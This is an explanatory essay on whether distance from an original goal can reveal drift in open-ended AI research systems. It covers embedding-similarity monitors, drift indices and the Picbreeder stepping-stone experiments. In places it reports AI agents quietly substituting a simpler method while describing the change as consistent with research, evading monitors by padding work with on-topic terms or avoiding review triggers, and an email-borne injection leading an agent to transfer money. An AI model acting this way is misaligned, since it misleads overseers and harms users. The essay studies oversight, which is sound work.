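# Can distance from the original goal show that open-ended AI research is drifting? The stepping-stone argument

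## What is an open-ended research system, and what counts as drift?

An open-ended research system is an AI system that keeps producing results that are new to the people watching it and that they can learn from, with no final result that would complete the work. It may start from a goal that people set, but it picks many of its own intermediate problems, and after some weeks those problems can look remote from the goal. The people responsible need to know whether the system still serves them. One check is to measure goal distance, which is how dissimilar the current work is to the original goal. The stepping-stone argument, which comes from research on evolutionary computation, gives a reason to doubt this check, because successful searches also pass through results that look irrelevant.

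In a hypothetical case, a laboratory asks an AI system to find better battery materials. In the first week, the system screens known compounds for how easily lithium ions move through them. It then starts to represent each crystal as a graph, in which points stand for places an ion can sit and lines stand for jumps between them. By the third week it is proving statements about an abstract class of graphs, and for several weeks after that its notes don't mention compounds, voltages or lithium. Those notes could look the same whether the proofs might eventually yield a quick test for which crystals conduct ions well or the graph problem has simply replaced the search for battery materials.

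### Search as a loop

Open-ended research systems run some version of a four-step loop. Variation produces a new candidate, usually by changing or combining older ones. Evaluation gives it a score or a verdict, selection picks the candidates to develop next, and storage keeps candidates so the search can return to them. The candidates are artifacts, which are anything the system produces and can build on, such as an image, a program, a hypothesis or a paper. The archive is the stored collection of earlier artifacts, and a lineage is the recorded chain of ancestors and descendants linking them. In the battery case, the lineage of a theorem about graphs runs back through the diagrams of ion jumps to the first list of compounds.

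A conventional search has an objective, which is the result people want, and an objective function, which is a score that rises as candidates get closer to that result. The systems listed in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) include two that select by score. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to algorithms and an automatic test evaluates them. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and uses their results on two programming benchmarks to decide which agents to keep.

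Much of science has no such score. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) studied Station, a simulated research community in which AI agents choose their own directions, run experiments, publish papers inside the system and build on one another's findings. They call a task open-ended when no well-defined metric can assess progress on it. For instance, a complete list of the weights and computations in one circuit of a neural network describes the circuit accurately, but researchers value it much less than an explanation of how the circuit works.

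Without a metric, evaluation depends on judgement, which Du and Chung say can fail in two ways. The agents' sense of what matters may differ from that of human researchers. Agents may also take up easier questions and then justify them as important, a version of the streetlight effect, named after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. In Station, the agents spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers find uninteresting or unpromising. One might suspect the same of the graph problem, since a computer can check a proof far faster than a laboratory can test a battery.

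### Novelty and learnability

"Open-ended" can also describe a system's whole output over time, which is the sense that matters most from here on. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) defines a process as open-ended for an observer if, at any moment, it will still produce something new to that observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes "new" more precise, partly to exclude things like white noise on a television screen, which never repeats itself but soon becomes boring. Its definition requires the sequence of artifacts a system produces to be both novel and learnable for an observer.

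The observer studies every artifact up to time t and builds a model that predicts later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the loss, meaning how wrong the observer's prediction of artifact T is when the observer has seen artifacts only up to time t, and E for the average over any randomness in the system. The novelty condition is then:

For every t and every later T, there is a T′ after T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

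In words: freeze what the observer knows today and pick any future artifact. However hard that artifact is to predict, a harder one comes later. The learnability condition fixes the artifact and varies the observer's knowledge instead:

For every T and every pair of earlier times t < t′, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who has studied more of the history predicts any given later artifact better than one who stopped sooner.

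Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research laboratory whose artifacts are its papers and whose observer is a student elsewhere. The papers are novel because a student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even more surprising. They are learnable because reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the next one. Television static isn't novel in this sense, because an observer who has learned the distribution of the noise has nothing more to learn. If the television switches at intervals to an arbitrary new kind of noise, its output isn't learnable, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next.

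Taken literally, the conditions are very strict. A single artifact that became harder to predict after more study would break the second, and Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version that allows such exceptions with a small probability. They also allow systems to be open-ended only up to some time horizon. For example, AdA, an agent that trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, stopped producing much novelty after about a month. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt the same definition and place current AI agents on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended systems. This is probably the sensible reading for a laboratory whose system has been running for six weeks.

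Neither inequality includes a goal or a benefit to anyone. The observer's interests enter only through the loss, which determines which features of an artifact the observer tries to predict. A system can therefore fully satisfy the definition and still have drifted. For example, a graph theorist could find the battery system's output novel and learnable for a year while the laboratory that pays for it gets nothing. Hughes and colleagues themselves warn that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, an open-ended system may end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

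### The stepping-stone argument

A stepping stone is an artifact from which someone developed, or could have developed, a later artifact that people value. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that the artifacts that lead to an ambitious result often do not resemble it. A search that keeps only what looks closer to the goal will therefore discard some of them and may get stuck. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to tell in advance which artifacts lead there. We should therefore expect some artifacts to look irrelevant even when a search is going well, so apparent irrelevance cannot by itself show that the search has gone wrong.

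Lehman and Stanley were writing about how to search. The last of those sentences applies their point to oversight, and much of the dispute is about whether it still holds there.

Their own example is that humans look very little like their flatworm ancestors. They also draw on Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing among variants. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) describe how a search that selects for performance may come upon a precursor to wings and discard it because it does not yet improve the score. An objective is deceptive when moving measurably closer to it leads the search away from the route that reaches it. Lehman and Stanley (2011) use the example of a woven finger trap in *Abandoning Objectives*. Pulling the fingers apart is the obvious way to try to get free, but it achieves nothing, and the way out begins with pushing them together.

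### Drift, and what it is not

Drift is a lasting loss of connection between what a system works on and what the people it serves have reason to care about. A productive detour is work that looks unrelated to the goal but contributes to something people value later, even if that isn't the original goal. If the graph theorem never helps with batteries but gives engineers a better way to lay out power grids, the weeks on graphs were still a productive detour.

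Research on AI agents usually works with a narrower idea. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. This definition suits the paper's experiments, in which an agent manages a simulated stock portfolio under an explicit instruction and any departure is a fault. It suits research less well, because a researcher may have good reason to leave the original objective behind. A system can also keep to the wording of an objective and miss its point. The battery system would do this if it produced thousands of trivial variants of one known compound, all described in the right technical terms but useless.

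Under the wider definition, overseers can't identify drift directly from a log, because a log doesn't show what people have reason to care about or whether a loss of connection will last. They have to rely on drift signals, which are observations that are more likely if the system is drifting than if it is on a productive detour.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, through actions that may each be locally reasonable. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a literature review, which serves a research project but is not its purpose. Arike and colleagues call it intrinsification when an AI system adopts such an intermediate goal permanently. The graph problem entered the battery project as a subgoal like this, and the worry is that the system now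 treats it as a goal in its own right.

Three other things are easy to mistake for drift. One is a justified change of question. If the battery system finds good evidence that the bottleneck is the surface where the crystal meets the electrode, and that movement inside the crystal hardly matters, it should change its question. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reformulations that rest on accumulated evidence from those that merely fit what the agent is already doing. Its example of the second kind is an agent that sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and, one sensible step at a time, ends up working on benchmarks for prompt engineering. The paper recommends that an agent justify a new question with evidence and get explicit confirmation before adopting it.

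In practice, it can be hard to tell drift from a reformulation in response to evidence. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One agent, working on a model for tabular data, tried to build a detector, failed, and then argued that no such detector could exist. This resembles a reformulation in response to evidence, but the agent had dismissed six approaches within fourteen hours, and the expert reviewer called its generalisation "a huge leap". The set-up may have contributed, since it required a paper and gave the agent no way to abstain.

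Failing at the task is also different from drifting. Both agents in that study understood their questions and proposed directions close to those of the original authors, who still rejected both papers. An agent that works on the right problem but does it badly needs more skill or better tools, and measuring its distance from the goal would reveal little. Some cases are borderline. Menon and colleagues tested trading agents that recognised the correct goal and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. They count this as goal drift, but under the wider definition it looks more like incomplete execution.

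Agents can also drift when they meet a technical obstacle. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) uses the term implementation drift for cases where an agent responds by swapping the specified idea for a simpler, more familiar one. In one case, the agent was meant to combine a particular world model (a learned simulator of an environment) with a tree-search planning method. When training hit time limits with 1% of the steps complete, the coding agent rewrote the script around a simpler standard method and described the change as in line with current research. The substitute superficially resembled the original idea, so a check on subject matter could easily miss the change.

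The last kind of work that can be mistaken for drift is work that people cannot yet follow. Legibility is how well people can follow what an artifact is and why it works, and an artifact can be legible or useful without being both. Hughes and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. At some point in its training, an average player can no longer learn from its style, though it plays at a superhuman level. If the battery laboratory's chemists cannot read the graph proofs, that reflects their training and how the system presents its work, but it does not yet show that the proofs are useless.

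### Choosing the next step and watching the whole

A measure of closeness to the goal can be used to select what the search develops next, or to monitor the search and tell an overseer when it may have gone astray. In the battery case, a selector that ranked tasks by their similarity to "better battery materials" would probably have dropped the graph problem in the second week. A monitor using the same measure would have let the system continue and sent someone a message. Wang and colleagues propose such a monitor, which flags a research agent's queries once their similarity to the original question falls below a threshold.

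The stepping-stone argument grew out of evidence about selection. Lehman and Stanley introduced an algorithm called novelty search to test the idea. It rewards a candidate for behaving differently from its contemporaries and from those already in the archive, and gives no credit for closeness to the objective. But as Lehman and Stanley note in *Abandoning Objectives*, the algorithm must still check each candidate against the goal criteria to determine when to stop. A search can therefore check candidates against its goal without using that goal to select them.

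This precedent is narrower than it may look, because the stopping test only detects whether a candidate has reached the goal. It does not show whether a candidate that falls short is likely to lead there, which is what an overseer of the battery system wants to know in the fifth week.

A distance measure meant only for monitoring can end up steering the research. If a low similarity score automatically cuts the computing budget for a line of work, the measure again affects which work continues. The same happens less visibly if the system learns which topics trigger a review and begins to avoid them. In both cases, the objection to steering by distance applies in full.

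## How is an agent's distance from its original goal measured?

Most measures of goal distance compare the question people gave the system with something it has just written, such as a search query or a page of notes. The simplest measures count shared words. Jaccard similarity, for example, divides the number of words that two texts have in common by the number that appear in either. The result is easy to check by hand, but *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) warns that word-based measures can exaggerate drift because they flag harmless paraphrase. In the battery case, a note on "electrolytes for rechargeable cells" shares no words with "better battery materials", though a chemist would see that the two are related.

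### Turning text into vectors

Embedding models largely get round this problem. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A monitor embeds the original question once, embeds each new text as it arrives, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors a and b:

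cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it means that only their directions affect the similarity. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. Goal distance is 1 minus the similarity.

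Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and single entries rarely have a plain meaning. For illustration, suppose there are only three, which stand for batteries, ion movement and abstract mathematics. The laboratory's question gets the vector (4, 3, 0), and the system's work over four weeks might look like this:

| Week | Work | Vector | Similarity to the question | Similarity to the previous week |
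|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screening known compounds | (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 | – |
| 2 | Representing crystals as graphs of ion jumps | (1, 2, 2) | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 3 | Proving statements about a class of graphs | (0, 3, 4) | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| 4 | Generalising those statements | (0, 5, 12) | 0.23 | 0.97 |

For week two, the top line is 4×1 + 3×2 + 0×2 = 10. The lengths are 5 and 3, so the similarity is 10/15, or 0.67. A monitor with a cut-off of 0.5 would flag week three. The last column moves the other way because the system is settling into its new subject. Someone who compared each week only with the one before would see a sudden change in week two and very little afterwards.

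### A threshold and a slower second loop

The proposal by Wang and colleagues for research agents uses a cut-off of this kind. The monitor flags the agent's current query q when sim(q, Q) < δ, where Q is the original question and δ is a threshold the designer chooses. This check is part of a fast inner loop meant to keep the agent on its present question. The agent also keeps a structured record of the question, its current hypotheses and the evidence for and against them. The surrounding software shows the agent this record again every so many steps, because search results and error messages otherwise bury the original instruction.

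If reminders don't work and the queries stay far from Q for several rounds in a row, a slower outer loop takes over. In this loop, the agent must justify a new question. The loop can also split the goal into new subgoals or refer the matter to a human. Wang and colleagues take the design from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who described regulation on two timescales. A fast process corrects ordinary disturbances, and a slow one changes the limits when the system keeps breaching them. Wang and colleagues argue that merging the two processes produces either rigidity or uncontrolled drift.

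Their example of an agent that drifts from the limits of language-model reasoning to prompt benchmarks shows why they want the second, outer loop. By the time the agent's queries are far from Q, its working context is full of material about benchmarks and the diluted goal has come to seem normal, so another reminder may not help. The outer loop instead checks whether the evidence showed the original question to be ill-posed.

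Used this way, a low similarity score triggers a review rather than ending the work. This is much easier to defend than automatically cutting the computing budget, although each reminder still steers the agent slightly back towards Q.

The outer loop doesn't fit the battery case well, however, because the question about batteries is well-posed and doesn't need reformulating, yet the graph work may be a useful subgoal. Wang and colleagues have the agent maintain an explicit list of subgoals, which might cover this case if the system had added the graph problem to it in week two. Someone would still have to judge whether the subgoal was worth several weeks, and the similarity score doesn't help with that.

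The proposal comes from a position paper with no experiments, which sets no value for δ and describes the outer loop as largely unimplemented in current systems. Something close to the inner loop does exist. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, built a controller that watches search agents and computes up to four signals at each step:

- how similar the current query is to the user's question
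- how much it differs from the previous query
- what share of the retrieved documents is new
- how many of the question's criteria the agent has covered

A language model controller uses these signals to decide whether the agent should continue, rethink its search, or stop and answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions with short, checkable answers, the controller reduced searches by an average of 14 per question across seven agents and raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

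Soudani and colleagues used similarity to the question as a guardrail, treating a value that fell too low as a warning of drift. They kept it switched on in every configuration they compared, so it is hard to say how much it contributed. The share of new documents was the most informative of the other signals. The agents' main problem was that they kept returning to documents they had already found, which is closer to the opposite of drift.

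### Other reference points

A monitor can compare an agent's work with something other than the original question, such as the agent's first search query. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured "query drift" as 1 minus the cosine similarity between an agent's first and last search queries. They removed details such as time period, place or technical terms from users' questions and gave both versions to three research agents. With the vaguer questions, the agents' queries drifted further and their answers met fewer of the needs in the complete question, but their citations supported their claims about as well as with the complete questions.

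This is some evidence that greater distance is correlated with serving people less well. But the missing details may have caused both the greater distance and the worse service, so the result doesn't show that a large distance predicts a poor answer in any single run. Also, when distance is measured from the first query, an agent that misread the question in that query and stuck to the misreading would get a drift score near zero.

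Other measures track how fast the distance changes. The survey by Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, includes formulas for "drift velocity", the change in distance from a fixed reference state per step, and "drift acceleration", the change in that velocity. They describe velocity as a way to tell benign adaptation from dangerous drift. The formulas concern a model's internal state, but the same arithmetic works equally well on text. In the battery table, goal distance rises by 0.29, then 0.31, then 0.13. The velocity drops in week four, when the work is furthest from batteries, so a low velocity may only mean that the system has already moved to a different topic.

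A third group of measures compares an agent with its own earlier behaviour. The Agent Stability Index, which Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes for teams of agents, combines twelve measures in four groups. These cover the consistency of responses (R), the use of tools (T), coordination between agents (C) and behavioural boundaries (B), which include output length, new kinds of error and how often humans intervene. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect stability, and the index is a weighted sum of the group averages:

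ASI = 0.30 R + 0.25 T + 0.25 C + 0.20 B

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The monitor recomputes the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Rath counts departure from the original intent as one kind of drift, but none of the twelve measures compares the agents' work with a goal. Suppose the battery system replaces its materials database with a proof checker, so that T falls to 0.3 while R stays at 0.8 and the other two at 0.9. The index is then 0.24 + 0.075 + 0.225 + 0.18 = 0.72, which would trigger an alarm if it lasted, whether or not the change of tools was sensible.

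Rath reports that success rates fall from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones. These figures come entirely from simulated workflows, so they don't measure how often real agents drift or how much harm it does. The workflows were jobs like compliance checks and automated reports, where people have good reason to want the same behaviour every month.

Designers can also write the baseline themselves. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that compares each user prompt with short texts describing wanted and unwanted behaviour, then subtracts one similarity score from the other. On a synthetic test of 100 prompts, its final version ranked pairs of aligned and deviating prompts correctly about 92% of the time. For systems that improve themselves, *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index that combines semantic, lexical, structural and distributional signals.

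Sheth and colleagues are more concerned with harm than with relevance. They suggest letting an open-ended system try a candidate x only if it is close to some behaviour s already known to be safe, so that d(x, s) ≤ ε, where d is a distance and ε is the permitted radius. This rule limits what the search may do next, so it steers the system as well as monitoring it. Its effect depends heavily on the choice of d. If d reflects potential harm, a graph theorem is probably very close to known safe work, but if d reflects subject matter, the same theorem may fall outside the permitted radius. They also suggest novelty budgets, which limit how much one artifact may differ from the last. These budgets restrain sudden jumps, but many small permitted changes can still take the system far from where it started.

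All of these measures use a reference that somebody fixed or recorded, and most use only one. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) argues that a task usually has no unique correct route. Two agents can read the same information in different orders, or use different software calls to reach the same result. The paper therefore defines drift relative to a set of acceptable trajectories, which are complete sequences of steps that each accomplish the task. Drift begins at the step where the agent's run stops fitting any trajectory in the set. An unusual step is harmless as long as at least one valid route contains it.

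This is the least strict of the definitions. It allows detours in principle, but in practice somebody has to know which routes are valid. El Hamraoui and colleagues don't list the routes when the system runs. Instead, an outside detector supplies the suspected starting point, and a small language model then judges individual steps against the task.

The choice of reference decides what each method would say about the graph work:

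| Measure | Compares current work with | Would it flag the graph work? |
|---|---|---|
| Query-similarity threshold | The initial goal | Yes, from week three |
| Query drift | The agent's first query | Probably, since the distance reaches 0.69 |
| Novelty budget | The previous step | In week two, if at all |
| Agent Stability Index | Behaviour in the first 20 interactions | Perhaps, if the tools change |
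| Safe neighbourhood | Known safe behaviours | Not if distance reflects harm |
| Set of acceptable trajectories | All valid routes | Unknown, because nobody can list the routes |

### Where distance is the right check

Embedding measures take little compute. Once the monitor has a vector for the question, each check needs one more embedding and some multiplication. Soudani and colleagues' whole controller, including its calls to a language model, added only about 10% to the time the agents spent on reasoning and retrieval. In *Nautilus Compass*, a model that reads both texts together took 36 times as long and gave no measurable improvement. The checks also need no human reader or access to the model's weights.

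The biggest advantage of a similarity score may be that it is available as soon as the agent writes a query, while it could take years to learn whether a theorem about graphs helps anyone build a battery. An overseer who has to decide this week can't wait that long. However, an agent could keep its score high by adding battery terms to unrelated work, and *SAHOO* leaves the robustness of its drift detector against adversaries to future research.

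Distance from the goal is the right thing to monitor when a task is bounded and people know the ways to complete it. El Hamraoui and colleagues test their framework on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks through simulated apps. If a user asks an agent to pay one bill and an instruction hidden in an email leads it to start transferring money to a stranger, no acceptable way of paying the bill includes that step, so nobody would defend it as a stepping stone.

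The same holds for much critical infrastructure. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a goal-drift score that compares an agent's intermediate plans and actions with its original specification and counts failures to act as well as wrong actions. Similarly, Menon and colleagues could measure drift in simulated trading because the instructions specified what the agent should do.

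Question answering gives the clearest evidence that monitoring an agent against its goal can improve performance. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* uses a language model as the supervisor instead of an embedding distance. The supervisor first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement to estimate how likely an intervention is to change the outcome, and reasons more slowly about what to do only if that estimate is high enough. Across seven benchmarks, the trained supervisor raised performance by 6.66 points with fewer than one intervention per task, compared with 1.84 points without the training. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has already found the actress it needed but keeps searching for the same film. An embedding score could easily miss this because the searches are still on topic.

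That training depended on knowing how each task should end. The researchers continued each task from the same point with and without an intervention, then compared the final rewards. A laboratory can't do this for a graph theorem whose value may take a decade to appear. Wang and colleagues note that feedback is immediate when an agent writes code and runs tests, but sparse and delayed in research. They conclude that a research agent's outer loop should be slower to declare that the goal needs changing.

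*Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) distinguishes goal-driven research from cumulative research. Goal-driven research has a narrow target, such as finding an antibody against a new pathogen, and a natural stopping point. Cumulative research explores a broad topic such as cancer biology, where findings open new questions and their perceived importance changes over time. The battery project contains both. Screening known compounds follows a familiar procedure, so a tight threshold there would catch real mistakes and raise few false alarms. The graph work has no such procedure, and a threshold tuned on the screening stage would flag it every day.

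## What did Picbreeder show about the route to a result?

Much of the evidence for the stepping-stone argument comes from Picbreeder, a picture-breeding website. The site stored the ancestors of published images, so researchers can trace how users arrived at a good picture. They can also set that picture as a target and test whether a search guided by distance from the target reaches it.

### How people bred pictures

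A Picbreeder user saw 15 images at a time and picked one or more they liked. The software combined and mutated the chosen images to produce the next 15, and the user picked again. Users could publish images they were happy with, and anyone else could then branch from a published image, which means evolving it further in their own direction.

Branching matters because it lets other people continue a lineage when one person tires. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) note in *Picbreeder* that one person normally keeps going for only 10 to 20 generations, whereas many people can contribute to a published lineage. By then, users had published more than 7,000 images from over 140,000 generations of breeding, although most visitors to the site showed little interest in breeding anything.

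Each image came from a small network of simple mathematical functions, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), and the software mutated this network rather than the pixels. To draw the image, the program feeds the network the coordinates x and y of each point and its distance d from the centre, and the network returns a shade of grey or a colour for that point. Some of the functions create regularities across the whole picture. A Gaussian, or bell curve, has the same value at x and −x, so one Gaussian near the start of the network can make the left half of the picture mirror the right. A sine function makes a pattern repeat.

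An algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) mutated the networks. It changes the strengths of the connections (the weights) and occasionally adds a new connection or function. The first networks in Picbreeder had one hidden node and five connections, so the early images were simple. Later images could add detail to the regularities they inherited.

### The route to the Skull

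One of the site's best-known images is the Skull, a grey picture with recognisable eyes, nose and mouth. A chain of users reached it in 74 generations. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) shows its ancestors at generations 12, 20, 36 and 49. They include shapes like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and nothing about them suggests a skull. Users picked these images because they liked them. At 15 images per generation, the whole line involved only about 1,100 images.

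Users who wanted a particular image, such as a flower or a butterfly, often found Picbreeder frustrating. Newcomers with no fixed expectation frequently found an appealing image within 10 to 30 generations. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch, though they report no experiment on this.

People guided the search at every step by looking at the images and choosing one, even though nobody was aiming at a skull. The donut had no visible connection with skulls, but the person who picked it found it interesting. A 2026 repeat of the experiment used AI models instead of people to make these choices. In the battery case, nobody outside the system has looked at the graph theorems and judged them worth having, so the parallel with Picbreeder is weaker than it first seems.

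### The same images as targets

Woolley and Stanley tested what happens when a search aims at such images. They took six published pictures (Simple, Crescent, Eye, Warp, Butterfly and Skull) and used the same algorithm and kind of network, but replaced the human user with a formula. They ran 20 searches for each picture. They also raised the population from 15 to 150 and let each search run for up to 30,000 generations, which allows 4.5 million images per search.

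The formula scored how closely a candidate matched the target. It compared the shade of each of the 128 × 128 pixels and the change in shade between neighbouring pixels, which picks out edges. It converted each mismatch into a penalty between 0 and 1 that rises steeply at first and then levels off. If shades run from 0 to 1, a mismatch of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.39 and a mismatch of 0.5 gives 0.92. The score was 1 minus the square of the average penalty, and a run succeeded if it scored above 0.75.

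The table compares each original Picbreeder image with the average of the runs that reproduced it:

| Target | Generations for the original | Original network | Successes in 20 runs | Generations when successful | Network when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 6 functions, 5 connections | 14 | 3,774 | 19.5 functions, 23.4 connections |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 functions, 7 connections | 11 | 3,500 | 20.3 functions, 26.4 connections |
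| Eye | 12 | 10 functions, 16 connections | 1 | 4,840 | 18 functions, 24 connections |
| Warp | 5 | 9 functions, 12 connections | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 25 functions, 75 connections | 0 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 23 functions, 57 connections | 0 | – | – |

Even the successful runs produced bloated networks. For the Crescent, the average network had nearly four times as many connections as the original. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the scoring formula. Any small change that makes one patch of the picture more like the target raises the score, and each such change tends to add structure. The network ends up as a collection of local fixes, whereas the original had a few functions that shaped the whole image.

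The failed runs, by contrast, produced networks that were too small. The ten Skull runs that Woolley and Stanley show in detail ended with 22 to 29 connections, compared with 57 in the original. After 30,000 generations, the search had apparently stopped finding additions that improved the score. Woolley and Stanley expect more complex targets to be harder to reproduce, and the Butterfly and the Skull fit that pattern. The Warp fits less well, because no run reproduced it even though a user found it in five generations and its network is smaller than the Eye's.

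To check that the formula was a reasonable guide, they gave the search the correct network structure for the Simple image and had it tune only the five weights. This time 19 of 20 runs succeeded, with a median of 135 generations. So the formula can lead a search to an image when the structure is already in place. But this was the easiest target, so the check is only weak evidence on whether the same formula could ever have guided a search to the Skull.

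The main experiment also gave the search a target and removed the people at the same time. Woolley and Stanley didn't run an automatic search without a target, so their results can't separate the harm done by having a target from the harm done by losing human judgement. The Skull was also picked from thousands of published images after it had turned out well. Woolley and Stanley accept that NEAT found it only once, but argue that the fair test of a search is whether it keeps producing interesting images of any kind.

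### Would a better measure of similarity do worse?

Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of similarity would do worse than this formula, even if the formula is crude. Their evidence is the original route to the Eye, which a single user found in 12 generations. For roughly the first seven, the images look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate measure would have given them even lower scores. The one automatic run that reached the Eye passed through images that did resemble it, and needed 4,840 generations. They conclude that trying to formalise the objective better is misguided.

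This assumes that a better measure would compare finished pictures much as the old one did, only more strictly. A measure could also be better because it responds to features that early and late images share.

In *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney tried a measure of this second sort, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS passes two images through a trained vision network and compares the features the network extracts. This matches human judgements of likeness more closely than comparing pixels does. Dean and Cheney used it to steer NEAT towards five images, four of them from Picbreeder, including the Skull. The search got stuck early on simple, blurry images when it was steered by pixel error, but with LPIPS it usually found the right general shape, though little detail.

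They got a larger gain by changing how the search sets its weights. Plain NEAT gives a new piece of structure more or less random weights and evaluates it immediately. Before deciding whether to keep a new network, Dean and Cheney tuned its weights by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributes to the error. This raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding sine and cosine waves as inputs, which help a network draw fine detail, raised it to 0.71. Plain NEAT reached only 0.50, even when it ran for 6,500 generations instead of 200 to make the amount of computing comparable.

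So at least one better measure did not do worse, though the evidence is modest. The comparison between LPIPS and pixel error rests mainly on how the images look, and Dean and Cheney's version of NEAT grew its networks much faster than usual. Dean and Cheney also caution that their results probably depend on the images they chose.

### Other ways to search for the same image

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, still scored images by their distance from the target but changed which images competed with each other. Quality-diversity algorithms build a large collection of good solutions that differ from one another. The paper uses MAP-Elites, which divides its archive into cells and keeps the best image found so far in each. A new image competes only with the image already in its cell.

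*Accelerating Evolutionary Design Exploration with Predictive and Generative Models* (Gaier, 2020) describes how the team divided the archive along two dimensions. The first was the number of connections in the network, so that a newly enlarged network didn't have to beat a small one that had already had time to improve. The second was roughly how unfamiliar the image looked. The team measured this by training another network to compress and rebuild the images already in the archive, then checking how badly it rebuilt the new one.

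In 16 runs per method on a 28 × 28 pixel version of the Skull, MAP-Elites matched the target far better than NEAT did. The image was much coarser than the one in the 2011 experiment, which probably made the task easier, but both methods were tested on the same version. Distance from the target still helped guide the search. Gaier argues that a search for novelty alone would not have found this image, because the space of possible images is practically endless and nothing would have led the search to the right part of it.

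Gaier had met a similar problem in engineering. A search for aerodynamic shapes that selected only for better performance found a wedge and then made little further progress. Reaching a teardrop or a wing would have required passing through less aerodynamic shapes, which the search discarded.

The most direct challenge to the 2011 result comes from gradient descent, the method used to train most modern neural networks. At each step, it calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, then makes all those changes together. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) started from random weights and trained a network to reproduce the Skull, using only the squared pixel error. After 100,000 steps, the result looked identical to the original.

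The network's structure made a large difference. Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts on the sparse, irregular network that Picbreeder's users had evolved. It succeeded once Kumar and colleagues converted that network into a regular, densely connected one that could carry out the same computation.

| Search | How it used distance from the Skull | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder users | Not at all | Found it in 74 generations |
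| NEAT (Woolley and Stanley) | To choose parents, by pixels and edges | Failed in all 20 runs |
| MAP-Elites (Gaier and colleagues) | To choose within each cell, by pixels | Much closer than NEAT |
| NEAT with tuned weights (Dean and Cheney) | To choose parents and tune weights, by perceptual features | Recognisable approximations |
| Gradient descent on the evolved network (Kumar and colleagues) | To tune weights, by pixels | Stuck in all three attempts |
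| Gradient descent on a dense network (Kumar and colleagues) | To tune weights, by pixels | Looked identical |

An objective is therefore deceptive only for a particular way of searching. Closeness in pixels was a poor guide for NEAT, which makes a few random changes and keeps the ones that score well, but it worked well for a method that could adjust all the weights of a dense network together. Woolley and Stanley wrote that there is no reason in advance to expect distance from an objective to track the essential stepping stones. That may be right, but the Skull turned out to have no essential stepping stones, because gradient descent reached it without first producing a donut or a dish.

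Gradient descent had a big advantage because it was given the finished picture. It could compare its output with the target at every pixel and calculate which changes would bring it closer. A laboratory that wants a better battery has only a description of what it wants, and it can't calculate which small change to a half-finished theorem would bring it closer. For such research, the runs that failed may be the more relevant comparison.

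### The same picture with a different interior

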